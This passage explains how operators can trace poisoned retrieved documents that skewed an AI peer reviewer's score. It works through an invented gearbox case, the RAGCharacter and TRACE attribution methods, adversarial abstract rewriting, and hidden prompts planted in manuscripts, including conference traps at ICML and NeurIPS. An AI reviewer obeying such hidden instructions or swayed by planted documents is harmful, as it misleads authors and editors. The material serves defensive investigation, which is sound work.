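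An operator can remove a document in two ways. Deleting it from the saved context shows whether its text affected the review. Excluding it from the corpus and repeating the search shows what the review would have been if nobody had posted it, but another document then takes its place and may cause the change. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) warns about this confusion and works only from the logged prompt. Deleting from the saved context is the better first test. The operator also has to redo any summary of the search results without the document.

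### An invented case

Suppose the AI reviewer gives the gearbox paper a 4 and says the method is already known, while two human reviewers give it a 6 and a 7. The saved context contains eight retrieved documents, including the forged abstract from June and a planted survey that describes the method as well established.

The operator runs the unchanged review 20 times and gets two 3s, twelve 4s and six 5s, with a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.6. The operator then runs each altered context 20 times.

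| Documents removed | Mean score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | |
| Forged abstract | 4.3 | +0.1 |
| Planted survey | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Genuine article with a better result on the same dataset | 4.9 | +0.7 |
| Any one of the other five | 4.0 to 4.4 | −0.2 to +0.2 |
| Forged abstract and planted survey | 6.1 | +1.9 |
| All eight | 6.7 | +2.5 |

The difference between two means of 20 runs has a standard error of about 0.2. With eight single removals to compare, a change has to reach about 0.5 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Only removing the genuine article produces a change that large, so an investigator who stopped here would wrongly suspect it and miss both forgeries.

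Removing either planted document alone changes nothing because the other is enough to make the model treat the method as old. Removing both raises the score by 1.9 points. Testing all 28 possible pairs of the eight documents would take 560 runs, so it makes sense to start with pairs that agree on the disputed point.

A useful shortcut is to start with no retrieved documents and add each one on its own. If the forged abstract alone lowers the score from 6.7 to 4.8, and the survey alone lowers it to 4.9, eight tests have exposed both. But this version can miss documents that work only in combination, such as a survey that influences the model only when the source it cites is also present. Running both versions, plus the test of the suspicious pair, takes 380 reviews, or about $460 at ScholarPeer's published price.

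The operator now reads the three documents that matter. The genuine article reports 95% accuracy on the dataset where the submission reports 93%, so the reviewer had a fair reason to lower the score. The forged abstract has no full paper, and nobody can find its recordings. The survey's only source for its claim is the forged abstract. The specialist therefore reads the submission alongside the genuine article, without the other two documents. The specialist's score doesn't need to match 6.1, which is only the score this model gives without the forgeries and may be too high or too low.

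If removing all eight documents had barely moved the score, the cause would probably be in the paper, the instructions or the model. The paper's wording alone can raise the score. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reports that adversarial rewriting of the abstract raised ratings by 1.31 points out of ten with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. The rewriting took about five minutes and cost about a dollar. An investigator could rerun the review with a plainly worded abstract, but a lower score would show only that the model is sensitive to phrasing. Gal found the rewritten abstracts hard to tell from ordinary editing, so they are poor grounds for an accusation.

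### Methods that trace a wrong answer

Cui and Liu's RAGCharacter automates parts of this search for question-answering systems. It looks for the few words responsible for a wrong answer. It starts with the highest-ranked passage that contains the answer, masks the answer there and reruns the model. If the answer stays the same, it masks whole passages one at a time, then sentences within the most influential passage, then phrases, and finally shortens the best phrase by repeatedly halving it. In their example, a system names Sydney as Australia's capital, and the search narrows from three passages to the sentence containing that claim.

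RAGCharacter keeps each mask in place and searches again, for up to three rounds. This lets it find two planted passages that repeat the same answer, even though masking either one alone has no effect.

Cui and Liu measured accuracy with an F1 score, which combines the share of marked characters that were planted with the share of planted characters that the method marked, and has a maximum of 1. Averaged over six models, the method's F1 ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO, depending on the attack. Methods that flag whole passages scored at most 0.14 on Natural Questions, but they could not score well because the planted words filled only a small part of each passage.

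RAGCharacter's high accuracy scores are weaker evidence for its masking search than they seem. It finds one span by matching the wrong answer to the retrieved text and another by masking and rerunning, and the scores use the matched span. They also cover only cases in which the model repeated a planted answer. GPT-5-mini did so in 3% to 10% of its responses and mostly declined to answer, so its score is based on few cases.

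Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, take a different approach with a method called TRACE. It measures how strongly each token in a document affects the model's readiness to begin an answer:

influence(*xᵢ*) = ‖∇*ₓᵢ* log *P*(*y* | *x*)‖

Here *xᵢ* is the embedding of one token, *x* is the whole input and *y* is a fixed opening, "Yes, the answer is:". A large value means that a slight change to the token would noticeably change the probability of that opening. TRACE takes the most influential words from each document and looks for any that recur across several documents. It then repeats the calculation with the recurring words as the target, and raises an alert if influential words still recur.

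At a balanced setting, TRACE flagged 88% of poisoned sets of documents and 13% of clean ones. It picked out at least part of the attacker's answer about 81% of the time. But the attack was PoisonedRAG, whose five planted documents could fill all five places in a set, which is the easiest case for a method that looks for repetition. When Chen and colleagues built 17 clean sets in which at least three honest documents supported the same correct answer, TRACE raised an alert in 39% of tests. This matters in peer review because several honest papers may agree that an idea is old, and TRACE can't distinguish their agreement from agreement among planted documents.

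Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE for first-stage screening and say they did not test it on attacks that plant a single document. TRACE would probably miss the gearbox forgeries because its balanced setting requires a word to recur in four documents, and only two were planted. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations.

### Why a small change in a score is harder to trace

Both methods work only if the wrong answer appears in the retrieved text. None of the eight gearbox documents contains a score of 4, so RAGCharacter would have nothing to match and TRACE would have no repeated answer to find.

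An operator could still mask text and watch the score, but random variation makes this expensive. It is usually clear whether masking has changed a factual answer, whereas a score can shift between runs by chance. Suppose the suspected effect is a drop of 0.31 points, the size of GPT 5.1's response to an unfavourable field summary, and scores vary as much as in the gearbox case. Detecting the drop four times out of five would then take about 60 runs of each version. One full round of RAGCharacter's search tests around 30 masked versions, so it would need some 1,800 reviews and cost over $2,000.

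Slant is even harder to trace because it is spread across many phrases. If six gloomy sentences each lower the score by 0.05 points, showing the effect of one sentence takes nearly 2,400 runs of each version. The operator should instead remove the whole document or replace it with a neutral account of the same facts, although this test won't identify the exact words responsible.

Where the review allows it, it is better to trace a statement than the score. For example, the gearbox review claims that the method is already known. An operator can run the review 20 times with a document and 20 times without it, then count how often the claim appears in each set. A fall from 19 to 2 when the document is removed is obvious without elaborate statistics. The review may also name the document it relied on.

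### Influence, falsity and responsibility

| Finding | Evidence that can establish it | Gearbox case |
|---|---|---|
| The document influenced the review | Removal tests | True of the forged abstract, the planted survey and the genuine article |
| The document is false or deceptive | Registry records, the full text, the underlying data, replies from the named authors | True of the forged abstract and the survey |
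| A particular person planted it | Account records from the server, an admission, or other direct evidence | Not established for anyone |

A document that influenced the review may be honest, like the genuine gearbox article. A false document may also have reached the reviewer without anyone intending it to. ERR News' *Effect of research paper mills enough to start affecting LLM query results* describes paper mills, which sell authorship of scientific papers. The outlet's science desk found in an experiment that $800, 20 days and a few WhatsApp messages were enough to become an author of a paper ready for publication. Such a paper may mislead an AI reviewer even though its seller wanted only the fee, and the people named on it may not have written any of it.

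Motive is weak evidence of responsibility. The forged gearbox abstract would benefit a rival, but a field can contain dozens of rivals. Motive is even less informative when the planted documents praise a submission, because the authors, an overeager colleague, or a company that sells the method could have planted them. A rival could also plant clumsy praise in the hope that an investigator finds it and blames the authors.

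Asking the authors is sometimes enough, as it was for the journal that retracted the biomechanics article. According to Times Higher Education, the corresponding author also agreed to the retraction. Even then, people may disagree about intent. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, a commentary on the 18 preprints found in 2025, reports that one author planned to withdraw the affected paper, while another defended the hidden text as a legitimate test of whether reviewers followed the rules.

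A wrong accusation can affect someone beyond one conference. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* states that the conference collects the names of people it finds in violation and may share those names with other conferences, journals or organisations that ask.

### When the organisers hid the text

In 2026, the organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, set the same trap as ICML's organisers. To catch people who used AI against the rules, they hid instructions in papers telling any language model to put certain phrases in its review.

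At least one NeurIPS reviewer wrongly blamed a paper's authors for hidden text that the conference had inserted. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, had eight papers to review. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which made some of the hidden text visible. He assumed that the first paper's authors had put it there and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the flag after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading a discussion of the practice on Reddit.

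Auer was right that somebody had hidden an instruction to AI models in the file, but he was wrong to assume the authors had done it because the paper was theirs. Comparing the reviewers' copy with the file the authors uploaded would have settled the question, though only the organisers could easily do that. Identical text in unrelated papers suggests a common source, and another reviewer, Sara Atito of the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four of her assigned papers and in the organisers' copy of her own submission.

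The ICML organisers give far more detail in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). Some reviewers had agreed not to use language models, while others could use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. Only the first group faced penalties. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so any given pair had a less than one in ten billion chance of being chosen. A person checked every flagged review, partly to make sure the reviewer wasn't simply reporting the hidden text.

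| ICML 2026 outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Reviews flagged | 795, about 1% of all reviews |
| Reviewers who wrote them | 506 |
| Reviewers with more than half of their reviews flagged | 51 |
| Papers rejected as a penalty | 497, about 2% of submissions |
| Reviewers whose submissions those were | 398 |

ICML requires submissions to name a reciprocal reviewer, an author who will review other papers. If that person broke the agreement, the conference rejected the submission. The other 108 flagged reviewers did not have this role for an active submission. The organisers first described all 506 as reciprocal reviewers, then corrected the post on 26 March.

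The case for the practice is fairly strong where reviewers have promised not to use AI. The organisers estimated a 0.0001 probability of wrongly flagging even one review in the restricted group, and they did not rely on general detectors of AI-written text. The problem is also large. Semafor reports that 21% of peer reviews at a 2025 AI conference were probably AI-generated. Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, told The Transmitter that researchers had overwhelmingly supported the method.

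Auer objects that a trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that peer review depends on. Atito calls hidden prompts a poor mechanism that doesn't address the larger problems of peer review. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers can easily evade the method and that it may catch only the most careless. The penalty also falls on co-authors who may have had no part in the offending review.

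Misattribution is a further objection, but organisers could reduce the risk. The NeurIPS committee has told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the paper, but that doesn't help if a reviewer lowers a score without asking. A general notice that files may contain organisers' marks would reach everyone. The committee told The Transmitter that it couldn't discuss the prompts in detail without making them less effective. ICML's experience suggests that some loss of effectiveness might be tolerable, because ICML still caught 506 people even though its method was publicly known for almost the entire review period.

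The low ICML error rate doesn't automatically apply to NeurIPS. The Transmitter quotes "The claims of the paper" as one of the phrases in the NeurIPS prompts, and many human reviewers might write that themselves. If that phrase alone counted as evidence, false accusations would be much more likely than with two rare phrases drawn separately for each paper. The ICML organisers also concluded only that a reviewer had used a language model at some point, and made no judgement about intentions or the quality of the review.

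### Remedies

The paper needs a new review whether or not anyone identifies the culprit. Rerunning the AI reviewer without the planted documents is a start, but if the decision was close, a human reviewer who hasn't seen the earlier review should read the paper. The editor should also ask whether the human reviewers relied on the AI review, because deleting it doesn't undo its effect on them. The conference should allow time for this. When ICML deleted its flagged reviews, some area chairs, who oversee reviews for a group of papers, had to look for replacements.

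The same document may have affected other papers. The operator can search the provenance records for its identifier and content hash, and search for similar wording to find altered copies. The operator should also check stored summaries. For example, if the forged gearbox abstract appears in the logs of 12 other submissions, seven of them through one field summary, the operator rebuilds the summary, reruns all 12 reviews without either forgery, and sends those that change materially to an editor. Submissions near the acceptance threshold should come first.

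The operator then corrects the corpus. If a document is false throughout, the operator should remove it from the search index and tell its publisher or preprint server, since other reviewing systems may be retrieving it. If someone has added one false sentence to an otherwise useful page, the operator can remove only that sentence. An honest paper stays in the index even if it lowered a score. The investigator also keeps a sealed copy of everything removed, in case someone disputes the finding.

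The editor should show the reviewed paper's authors the documents that counted against them and the results of the removal tests, and give them a fixed period to reply before making a new decision. They may know at once that a supposed competing method doesn't exist, or that an apparent forgery is a real workshop paper. If the planted material favoured their submission, they should still get a fresh review, and should face no penalty unless direct evidence connects them to the planting. The people named on the suspect document should also have a chance to reply, because someone may have used their names without asking.
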